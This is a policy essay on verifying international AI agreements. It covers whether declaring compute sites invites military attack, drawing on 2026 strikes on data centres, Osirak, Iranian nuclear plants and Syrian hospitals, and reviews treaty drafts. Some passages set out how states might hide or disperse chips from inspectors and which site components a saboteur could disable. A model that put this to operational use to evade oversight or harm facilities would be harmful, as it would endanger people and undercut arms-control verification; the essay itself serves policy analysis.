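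They have more confidence in methods that rely on people: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Interviewers can ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for inconsistencies. An owner who evades one method may also become more exposed to another. Building underground or disguising the hall as another kind of facility may hide it from satellites, but will probably cost more and involve more people who could talk.

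Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how reliable these methods would be. A state could restrict the project to a small, closely watched group, and AI systems may soon do much of the work that now requires hundreds of engineers. The concern about AI replacing engineers has grown since they wrote. Construction and repair crews will be harder to replace with AI, so they may become more important sources than the researchers.

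For smaller sites, *If Anyone Builds It* relies heavily on the host government. Its officials could require owners to report their clusters, go through sales records, interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and send in the police if they suspected smuggling. This should work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but if the government is hiding them, the same officials will be protecting the site. The notes acknowledge this problem and rely instead on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections.

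Tracking chips from the factory would make the search easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, an overseer would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. But many chips already exist, and Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of them to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. If someone determined to hide chips held just 1% of the 3.36 million, they could fill 33 sites with 1,000 chips each.

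### One large site or many small ones

A state could also try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small sites, if the links between them were fast enough. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described work by Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed between sites about 100-fold. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000 each. They think a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford the split even if it raised the cost by 30%. They expect such training to become feasible but say its success at large scale is uncertain.

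Spreading the chips across more sites makes each one harder to find but gives searchers more to find. Suppose there are 20 sites, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery in a given year. An overseer would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that year. To keep that chance below 50%, the owner would have to hold the risk at each site to about 3.4%. In practice, the risks would be linked because the sites would share suppliers, network connections and senior staff, so one discovery could lead to the others.

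Finding one site would help an overseer much more than an attacker, because it could be enough to show that the state had broken the agreement, while bombing that site would destroy only a twentieth of the chips. Dispersal also leaves the total number of chips unchanged, so sales records would show the same purchases. Baker and colleagues therefore expect dispersal to weaken inspections much more than it weakens whistleblowing or the tracking of chips from factory to owner.

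In the longer run, better training methods may help concealment more than dispersal does. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If that continues, a training run that now needs a conspicuous campus could later fit in a building that nobody would notice.

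For now, an owner cannot realistically hide the location of a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. The owner may still be able to hide who uses the site and for what, which Epoch AI often cannot determine even after mapping every building. At around 10,000, an owner might keep the address from the public and from a small armed group, especially in a shared industrial building, but should assume that a major intelligence service could find it. At around 5,000, a state could reasonably hope to hide a site even from a rival state, though one disloyal employee might reveal it. At 1,000 or fewer, secrecy is practical if the owner can buy the chips without leaving a clear record and keep the staff small. A stored copy of a model's weights is even easier to hide because it needs no cluster.

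## Does declaring a site make an attack on it more likely?

In 2026 armed forces attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. These attacks show the danger of a site being known, what an attacker needs to know about it, and where the attacker can find that information. They do not show whether declaring a site adds to the danger, because none of the owners had declared those buildings to an international inspector. The evidence on that question comes from nuclear plants in Iraq and Iran and hospitals in Syria, which came under attack after someone had disclosed their locations.

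The yearly risk added by disclosure is m × (k₁ − k₀), where m is the chance that someone wants to attack the site and has the means, k₀ is the chance that this attacker already knows enough to do it, and k₁ is the same chance after the owner has declared the site. If m is 10% and k₀ is 95%, even publishing the address can add no more than half a percentage point. If the site is well hidden and k₀ is only 20%, publication could add eight points. A confidential declaration with a one-in-ten chance of leaking to the attacker would raise that 20% to 28%, adding 0.8 points. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that declaring a site does not change anyone's wish to attack it. The nuclear cases cast some doubt on that assumption.

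### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from a British defence think tank. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes by firing at Gulf states that host American forces.

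AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could verify the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Satellite pictures later showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

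On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved their work to other regions. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, in The Times of Israel, quotes a notice in which AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

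Iran does not appear to have explained how it found the buildings. AWS tells customers which country a region is in but does not normally publish street addresses, so these sites had some of the secrecy that an undeclared AI site would have, but it gave them little protection. SynMax (2026), an imagery company, compared pictures of an AWS site in the Emirates' Khalifa Industrial Zone from 1 and 2 March and examined other data centres in both countries. Its analysts either had the coordinates or could get them quickly. Resecurity, a security company, claims that Iranian operatives located data centres with Google Maps and two volunteer-edited maps, OpenStreetMap and Wikimapia. That is plausible, since anyone can use them, but it is one vendor's account.

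The attack on the Askar site suggests that Iran knew who was using the building as well as its address. *Bosch to Form New Semiconductor Business Division*, an ICT Business news round-up, reports that the building holds AWS equipment but that Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs it. A satellite picture would show a telecoms building, so to learn that Amazon was a tenant, Iran would have needed a contract, information from an employee or customer, or some measurement of the network. Iran may instead have guessed, or wanted to hit Batelco.

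Iran seems to have chosen which companies to target before it chose which buildings. Press.lv's *Новая цель войны?* reports that in March Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of about 30 sites that it called enemy technology infrastructure. The list included the Tel Aviv offices of Amazon and Microsoft, whose locations are not secret. Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, reports that in April the Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies that they accused of helping to plan American strikes. It also reports a hit on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. An attacker who starts from a company's name can search for its sites through its press releases, job advertisements and suppliers, and the company cannot hide all of these.

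Iran also did not need to know much about the buildings' defences, because a drone crew with the coordinates of a large, unprotected roof has most of what it needs to attack. A security consultant quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) says that data centres have prepared for car bombs, intruders and smuggled explosives, but that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

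### The video of Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is more like the sites an AI agreement would cover than the AWS buildings are. It is a one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American partners. On 3 April Iran released a video that threatened the project and showed its location on a map. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report from September, gives the caption as "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi.

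According to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), a military spokesman said Iran would strike if the United States attacked Iranian power plants and similar infrastructure.

Keeping the location out of the public record probably protected the site from people with few resources, at least until April, but it did not protect the site from Iran. The original plan for the whole project was a campus of 26 square kilometres, far larger than the Ajman data centre that analysts had followed in free satellite images. Iran also has its own imaging satellite, the Russian-built Khayyam. The Space Review puts the satellite's resolution at about 0.7 metres and says it is highly likely that Russia supplies Iran with further images.

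Iran thus had the address in April, when it was already firing at Emirati data centres. In September G42 said that work on the campus was going ahead as planned, though officials were considering spreading its later phases across the country. Iran had used the address to make a threat, which a state can do without launching an attack. A government that worries about declaring its sites may reasonably worry about this too, since a hostile state could use a published list to threaten those sites in any later dispute.

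The threat has also continued since the fighting stopped. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

### Yandex and the Ukrainian data centres

The exchange between Russia and Ukraine offers better evidence about cause, because the information available about the sites stayed much the same while the attackers' intentions changed. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres heavily in September 2026. Its attacks from 23 September onward damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukrainian drones then hit data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest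 internet company, at Sasovo on 8 October and at Kaluga and Vladimir within days. These were three of the company's six data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Kyiv called the strikes a response to the Russian ones.

These are probably the closest so far to attacks on working AI compute sites. Yandex kept two of its three supercomputers at Sasovo and the third at Vladimir. It had used the Sasovo machines to train its language model. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that all three run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace. The attacks halted work at Sasovo and Vladimir and knocked out several modules at Kaluga. Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers survived.

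Information about the Sasovo and Kaluga sites had been public for years before the attack. Sasovo opened in 2014, and in 2022 the regional governor publicly described its tens of thousands of servers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* cites official records on Kaluga: the city administration recorded the completion of the site's first phase in December 2023, and in October 2024 the national grid operator announced that the site could draw up to 49 megawatts. Ukrainian drones had been reaching targets at such distances since at least 2024. The public records therefore cannot explain why the attack came in October 2026, and Russia's own campaign is a much better explanation for the timing.

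That does not prove that the records were harmless. An attack needs a motive as well as a location, so a published location can go unused for years and still be necessary for a later attack. But Ukraine could probably have found the location even if Yandex and the Russian authorities had said nothing, because it gets satellite pictures from its allies and Yandex has many customers, contractors and former staff. The target at Sasovo is also somewhat uncertain, because the data centre stands on the grounds of the Sasta machine-tool plant, which supplies Russia's arms industry and is under British sanctions. The Kyiv Independent could not tell which of the two the drones were aimed at, but the later strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir make the data centre the more likely target.

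Russia had tried a mild form of concealment. On the day of the Sasovo attack, the independent outlet Verstka found that Yandex's map service blurred four of the company's data centres and did not identify them when users searched for their addresses. RBC-Ukraine's *"Яндекс" скрыл на картах дата-центры в четырех областях РФ* lists them as Mytishchi, Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Ukraine hit three of the four. Nobody outside the company knows when the blurring began, so these strikes are not a clean test of whether it protects a site.

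InternetUA's *Yandex почав приховувати військові об’єкти в Росії* (2026) describes an investigation by Swedish television and its partners, who counted 119 blurred areas on Yandex's maps of western Russia. In December 2024 a Moscow court ordered Yandex to hide the oil refinery at Ryazan, which Ukraine had already attacked several times. Prosecutors argued that the pictures made the refinery extremely vulnerable. Ukrainian drones hit it again in January 2025.

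Johan Huovinen, who teaches military strategy at the Swedish Defence University, told the investigators that blurring should still make it harder to choose targets, because planners study the types of buildings and antennas on a site. Matt Korda, an American nuclear weapons specialist, thought blurring was not worth the trouble, because analysts can buy pictures elsewhere, enemy states have their own satellites, and a blurred patch draws attention to the site. Korda's argument is stronger for a large site and a state attacker, but Huovinen's point matters more for the details inside the fence and for attackers who have only the free map.

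Ukraine and Russia have continued to attack each other's data centres. Ukraine struck one in the Saratov region that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The bank said its operations were unaffected, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. In November Russia's defence ministry said it had hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom but did not disclose where they were, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. On the night of 2 December Russian drones attacked a data centre in Dnipro. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) repeats the ministry's claim that Ukrainian forces used the centre to process intelligence and satellite images.

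Russia, like Iran, justified its strikes by how the building was used. Use also matters under the law of war. UA.News cites Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law, as saying that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A declaration that named a site's military customers could therefore give an attacker a motive and a legal argument, even if the attacker already knew the address. An overseer's finding that a site did no military work might have the opposite effect, but only if the attacker cared how the site was used.

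### Osirak

Iraq's Osirak reactor was a declared site. Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981.

Israel did not need the IAEA to find Iraq's reactor. Iraq had bought it openly from France in the mid-1970s and put it at Tuwaitha, a well-known nuclear research centre just outside Baghdad, where French technicians worked on it. Iranian aircraft had already bombed Tuwaitha in September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq war. If Iraq had kept the inspectors out, Israel and Iran would still have known where the reactor was, and Israel would have had one more reason to think that Iraq wanted a bomb.

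The inspections did not reassure Israel, whose government argued that Iraq could deceive the inspectors or expel them once it had what it needed. Shortly after the raid, Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee that the agency's checks could not be relied on to catch Iraq making material for a weapon. Inspection can lower m in the formula if the attacker believes the results, but Israel did not believe them.

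The UN Security Council condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. The raid's later effects support that judgement. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid turned a loosely organised Iraqi effort into a determined and secret weapons programme. Iraq put that programme in buildings it did not declare. An attack on a declared site can thus make its owner, and others who see it, less willing to declare future sites.

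### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's two uranium enrichment plants were discovered before Iran declared them. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly described a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Outsiders could soon see it in commercial satellite pictures, and the head of the IAEA first visited in February 2003. Iran was building the other plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about Fordow in a letter of 21 September 2009, probably because it realised that the plant had been found. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's existence, and American officials said that they had been watching it for years.

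Israel attacked Natanz on 13 June 2025, the first day of a twelve-day war, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Declaring the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow did not reveal their locations, since foreign governments had found both without Iran's help. But inspectors then visited for years, and the IAEA's quarterly reports described how many centrifuges were running and in which parts of each plant. Those reports go to the agency's member states, including Israel and the United States, and routinely reach the press. The attackers may well have learned something from them about which halls mattered most.

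Iranian officials went further and accused the IAEA of passing confidential information to Israel. They also accused its director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping to bring about the war with a critical report. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, the day before Israel attacked. Grossi rejected the accusations and said that the agency's reporting could not justify an attack. No independent investigation has confirmed that inspectors leaked targeting information. But American intelligence's use of the inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s gives host countries reason to be suspicious even without proof.

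The board's finding shows how a declaration can affect m. If an inspectorate reports a violation, or says that it can no longer vouch for a site, a hostile government can cite that as grounds for an attack. Israel's plans long predated the vote, so the finding is very unlikely to have caused the attack, but it may have made the attack easier to justify in public. A host deciding whether to admit inspectors has to weigh the risk from what they conclude as well as from the maps they make.

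The attacks left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, the law took effect on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors left the country two days later. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran renounced the agreement in November. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged facilities but not to Fordow, Natanz or the struck buildings at Isfahan. Before the war, inspectors regularly checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA could no longer verify where Iran kept this stock, which was about 440 kilograms.

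### Hospitals in Syria

Syria is the closest example of a declaration itself reaching the attacker. During the civil war, hospitals, clinics and other protected places in opposition areas could give their coordinates to a United Nations scheme called deconfliction. UN officials passed the coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition so that no air force could claim ignorance. Russia was fighting for the Syrian government, whose aircraft had been bombing hospitals for years. Air strikes kept hitting places that had shared their coordinates, and many doctors concluded that the information was helping the pilots.

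In 2019 *The New York Times* used intercepted Russian air force radio traffic and plane spotters' logs to tie Russian pilots to strikes on four hospitals within twelve hours that May. This is strong evidence about who dropped the bombs, but it does not establish where the attackers got the coordinates.

The UN Secretary-General set up a board of inquiry that year and published a summary of its report in April 2020. The board examined a handful of attacks in north-west Syria and judged it probable or highly probable that the government or its allies had carried out most of them, but it did not name Russia. It could not visit the sites, had no mandate to decide legal responsibility, and did not establish that anyone had used the UN's list to choose targets. Russia withdrew from the scheme in June 2020.

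Attacks that followed a declaration were not necessarily caused by it. Hospitals in the most dangerous places had the strongest reason to join the list, so listed hospitals would have suffered more attacks anyway. Some hospitals that stayed off the list were also attacked. Missiles destroyed one at Maarat al-Numan in February 2016. Its staff had asked Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that supported it, not to share its coordinates. A hospital in a town is hard to keep secret from an army with local informants, so k₀ must have been high for most of these hospitals.

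The risk of attack was lower for hospitals that had moved into caves and unmarked basements to escape the bombing. Staff who shared their hospital's address gave up that protection in exchange for a promise from governments that had ignored the same rule before. The scheme also had no penalty for recipients that misused the information. The board's evidence is too limited to establish how many attacks resulted from the list, though it would be surprising if none did.

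### Attackers without an air force

Governments can find large buildings on their own, but a lone attacker or a small group might depend on public information. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this in *Mapping the Risks* (2004), after federal agencies had removed maps and other location data from their websites following the attacks of 11 September 2001. The researchers identified 629 public federal datasets with information about important sites, and asked whether an attacker would find that information useful and whether the attacker could easily get it elsewhere.

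They judged that fewer than 6% of the datasets could be useful to an attacker, and that fewer than 1% were both useful and unavailable elsewhere. They found none that were essential to an attacker. They thought attackers could choose from many targets and sources, and needed current, detailed information about a target that federal maps seldom contained. Attackers could get much of that information by observing the target themselves.

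The study is old, and it rests on expert judgement rather than records of how attackers prepared. It also covered individual federal datasets in a country where most sites are already public. A treaty declaration would be more dangerous than a typical dataset because it would bring scattered facts together, confirm them officially and keep them current. If an attacker needed a few days to find each of a country's 50 largest AI sites, a leaked list would save them months of work, even though no entry on it was secret.

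The 2021 plot against an AWS data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, is consistent with RAND's account. Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up a building there with plastic explosive. According to the US Justice Department, he sent an acquaintance a list of data centre addresses and said he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He later drew a map of the site, marking routes in and out. The acquaintance was an FBI informant. Agents arrested Pendley in April 2021 when he collected what he believed were bombs from an undercover officer, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

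The department did not say in its announcement where Pendley found the addresses, but he had plenty of possible sources. In 2018 WikiLeaks had published an internal Amazon document that listed more than a hundred of its data centres, and those in northern Virginia are easy to see from the road. He was badly mistaken about what the attack would achieve, since no single building carries anything like 70% of internet traffic. He failed because he had talked about his plans on a militia forum, where a worried user contacted the FBI. Hiding the address might have delayed him, but he also had to obtain explosives, which was harder than finding a building and meant trusting a supplier.

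### Addresses and floor plans

The evidence is different for facts about the inside of a site. The locations of American bases in the Middle East are well known, and Iran damaged at least 20 US military sites there in 2026. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four of the largest bases for Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, and found Google Maps labels on headquarters, sleeping quarters, gyms and fuel points. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, Iranian strikes destroyed the building labelled as the main headquarters and a labelled gym whose visitor reviews indicated its busiest hours.

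Experts told Vandermeersch that such details could have helped Iran, which also had other intelligence, including Russian satellite pictures. He explained in The World's *How Google Maps leaves US service members exposed* (2026) that military planners combine these sources into a "pattern of life", a record of where people are likely to be and when. The match between labels and ruins cannot show that Iran used the labels, because Iran would have wanted to hit a headquarters anyway. But a satellite picture shows a building's roof and not its purpose, so a label could save an attacker real work in a way that the base's address could not.

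Fordow shows how much work it can take to learn a site's layout. Four days after the American strike, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that an officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had first seen pictures of the construction in 2009. The officer and a colleague then spent some 15 years studying the plant, including its geology, the earth that the builders removed, the ventilation shafts and the electrical systems. The aircraft dropped twelve very large bombs down two of those shafts. Fordow's location was public by late 2009, but the attack also required knowing where the shafts were and what lay beneath them. The Americans had learned much of this by watching from outside.

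An attacker needs less information to disable an AI site above ground. Its cooling units, generators and substation stand in the open, and destroying them could stop the chips even if the attacker knew nothing about the halls. Withholding a floor plan will therefore do little to protect such a site from missiles. It could do more against a saboteur, who needs to know which cable feeds which hall, where the spare transformers are and when the guards change shift. If inspectors need the layout, the owner would be safer showing it to them during a visit than giving them a copy to take away.

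## What would proposed AI agreements require states to declare?

How much a declaration increases the risk of attack depends on what the owner must disclose, and few proposals for an AI agreement specify this. The most detailed is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are best guesses, but they set out what a state would have to report and by when, so readers can work out what each rule would reveal.

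The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new International Superintelligence Agency before starting them.

### The register

Each state would also file a register of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The entry for each cluster would give its location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would submit the first version within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days.

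Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. The limit is 16 chips because that many would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to reach the banned level. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together over a network or exchange data between servers faster than 25 gigabits a second, so an owner cannot avoid the register by dividing a large cluster among several rooms.

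Inspectors need the declared locations to plan their visits, but an armed force could use them to choose targets. It would learn little from the entries for the largest sites, which it can probably find on its own. It would learn more from the entries for small sites, whose owners could otherwise hope to keep them secret. A cluster just over the limit has about 1/6,000 of the capacity of a campus with 100,000 H100-equivalents. An air force is unlikely to use a missile on two or three servers, but a thief might prefer them to a well-guarded campus.

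If a state declared the type and number of chips at each site, the agency could compare its declared capacity with sales records, but an adversary could use the same figures to rank the sites by value. Either could tell from the connections between chips which sites could train a large model and which could only run one. Serial numbers would stop an owner from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. They would not help an attacker with a missile strike, but a saboteur who knew of a fault in one production batch could use them to find where those chips had gone.

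The 90-day updates keep the agency's figures current, and anyone who obtained several updates could see how fast a state was expanding its compute. A leaked address would stay accurate for as long as the building was in use, unlike a leaked chip count, which would be out of date within months.

The drafters also suggest that states declare sites in stages. States would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The drafters reason that intelligence services need time to build up their search for small sites, and they worry that states would use the delay to hide chips. Staging would also reduce the risk from an early leak, because the first lists would mainly contain sites that rivals already knew about.

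The register goes to the agency, but the draft does not specify which of the agency's staff or member states may read it. The draft is stricter about training runs. The agency may not share what it learns about a declared run unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give all members enough information to judge for themselves. For everything else, the agency has only a general duty to protect the secrets it receives. Diplomats and technical experts from the member states would staff the agency, so the register could reach rival states through them.

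Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably object most. The draft lets the agency monitor sensitive sites less intrusively, but this affects only how inspectors check the chips. The register would still list any military cluster above the limit, along with its address.

### Moving chips and bringing them together

A state would have to give the agency at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and let it watch the move. Oversight is most needed during transport because chips are easy to divert then. They are also easy to steal or tamper with, and two weeks is enough time to plan a robbery. A shipment of 1,000 H100s would be worth about $31 million at the 2025 price. An owner who moves chips in an emergency, for safety or security reasons, may report it afterwards. This exception would help an owner who expected an attack, but an owner trying to evade oversight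 could falsely claim to expect one.

Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the agency certifies that they have been destroyed. Without this rule, a state could write off 5,000 chips as faulty and install them elsewhere.

The draft also requires states to consolidate their clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can reach. The suggested limit is 12 hours' travel from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state has too many sites for the agency to monitor, the agency can tell it to merge some. Large data centres could stay where they are under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

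Moving chips into fewer sites changes the risk of attack more than listing them in a register does. Suppose that a state has a million chips, with 600,000 at six well-known campuses and the rest at 400 sites of 1,000 each. An enemy that destroyed the six campuses would leave the state with 40% of its chips. If the state then moved the chips from the small sites into four new campuses, an enemy could destroy everything by hitting ten places. These numbers are invented, but a state that consolidated any large reserve of scattered chips would face the same problem, even if nobody leaked the register.

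States would also aim to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. Inspectors would then see fewer secrets that have nothing to do with AI. But an attacker could be more certain of what was in the building, and would have less reason to worry about cutting off a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

### Challenge inspections

A register lists only what a state declares, so the draft also provides for challenge inspections. Under Article X, the agency would need credible information about dangerous AI activities and the approval of a majority of its Executive Council to carry one out. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none would have a veto. China or the United States would therefore need seven other votes to block an inspection on its own territory.

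The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The searches matter most for small clusters, because two people with a van could remove a few servers in an hour. Nobody could empty a hall of 10,000 chips unseen in a day, although the operators could delete files or stop a forbidden training run.

Other rules protect the host. Each state faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year, which limits how much a rival could use them to see its military sites. The host and the state requesting the inspection must both approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. A host worried about spies, as Iraq was in the 1990s, could reject particular inspectors. It could also reject every competent inspector, so the agency would need to agree on lists of inspectors in advance.

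A request for an inspection also tells the host which site its rival suspects. The host may then work out how the rival found it, for instance by checking which employees knew about a hidden hall. A government might therefore not raise a weak suspicion, to protect a good source. The drafters want the agency to keep members' intelligence confidential for this reason, but the agency cannot hide from the host where the inspectors are going.

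### What other proposals would have states declare

Four researchers at MIRI later revised the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They kept the same register and deadlines but changed who runs the system. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body, and states would carry out the inspections themselves, using their own intelligence services. The technical body would have to approve each chip transfer in advance, whereas the earlier draft presumes approval for transfers within or between member states.

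The revision also reverses the earlier rule on training runs. The technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and an inspector from each country would have to approve every reported run in writing at the site. This should make cheating harder, and neither government would have to trust an international agency to report it. But each would have to open its sites to its main rival. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Their general voting rule requires both governments to agree, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory unless these inspections are an exception to the rule.

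Other proposals are less specific. Wasil and colleagues assume that states will declare their data centres, since they discuss how to find undeclared ones, but they leave it to later research to design the institution that would receive the declarations. Harack and colleagues compare five families of agreement but do not draft any. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites, so the rules would have to cover small data centres too. They also assume that a future treaty might cover secret military and intelligence work. Daley's advance declarations of large training runs would reveal a site only when it was about to do something the agreement covers.

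*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tracking chips through export licences. A seller would tell its government what it was selling, to whom, and where the chips might go next. Companies with a good record could simply report each resale or move. This register would contain many of the same facts as the treaty draft's, but it would belong to a national authority.

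| Proposal | What would be declared | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, chip transfers, training runs above 10^22 operations | a new agency; other readers of the register not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | the same | a technical body, which passes details of training runs to the US and China |
| Wasil and colleagues | large data centres, not itemised | left to later research |
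| Harack and colleagues | depends on the agreement; small data centres included | depends on the agreement |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | chip sales and moves | the seller's own government |

The registers in the two treaty texts pose about the same danger to an owner who fears leaks. Neither text has a clause that classifies the register, although both cite a classified exchange of coordinates between the United States and the Soviet Union as precedent. Adding such a clause would be easy and would not weaken any of the checks.

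### Should declared sites stay open to attack?

A secrecy clause would not settle whether sites should be protected from attack, because some proposals count a site's vulnerability as an advantage. The drafters write in the notes to the original draft that consolidation makes it "easier to strike offending asset concentrations". They point to Iran, which had agreed to run its centrifuges only at Natanz and Fordow, the two plants that Israel and the United States later struck.

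The draft would let a member sabotage, seize or destroy the chips as a last resort if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack, though possibly only afterwards. Yet the drafters are inconsistent about where the sites should be. In one note, they suggest building away from population centres, while in another they explain why they left that out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues use milder language, calling consolidated sites "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and omit the Iranian example. They still expect the prospect of sites being disabled to deter cheating.

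*Superintelligence Strategy* argues more generally that no major power will let a rival monopolize superintelligence, or lose control of it, if sabotage could prevent either. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI.

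Hendrycks and colleagues place bombing data centres late in their sequence of escalation, although their account is often reduced to it. Spying comes first, followed by hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data or model weights, and then open cyberattacks on cooling or power. They mention "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters", meaning physical attacks, in the abstract, but call such attacks "likely unnecessary" in the main text. They still want to keep the option open, so they propose that states formally agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each would remain exposed to the other. They also propose building data centres far from cities to spare civilians in an attack.

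The best argument for leaving sites exposed to attack is that states might then be allowed to keep their chips. Under the draft's assumptions about computing speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the banned level of training in under three hours and reach a thousand times that level in about four months. Sanctions seldom work that fast. If nobody could stop a state that broke the agreement, its rivals might insist on destroying the chips beforehand, an alternative the draft considers. A state can tolerate its rival's sites if it knows it could disable them in time. For large sites above ground, staying exposed seems to add little risk, since a major power can already find and hit them.

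Critics could object that states would refuse to join, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts when openness makes an attack too attractive to the monitor. Supporters can reply that staying out would not make a state safer. Under the draft, states outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members, and members could still attack them for trying to build superintelligence. That might persuade a small state that depends on imported chips, but it is much less convincing for a nuclear power, which can threaten to retaliate. The argument that everyone is already exposed also applies only to sites that are already large and known. It gives a state no reason to gather scattered chips into a few new targets.

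Another objection is that exposed sites give states a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that peace is worth 10 to each state, striking first is worth 6, and being struck is worth 0. A state would then do better to strike first if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 40%. The comparison with nuclear weapons favours the supporters, because a state that lost all its data centres could still retaliate with missiles and hackers based elsewhere. If the certainty of retaliation cut the value of striking first to 1, the threshold would rise to 90%.

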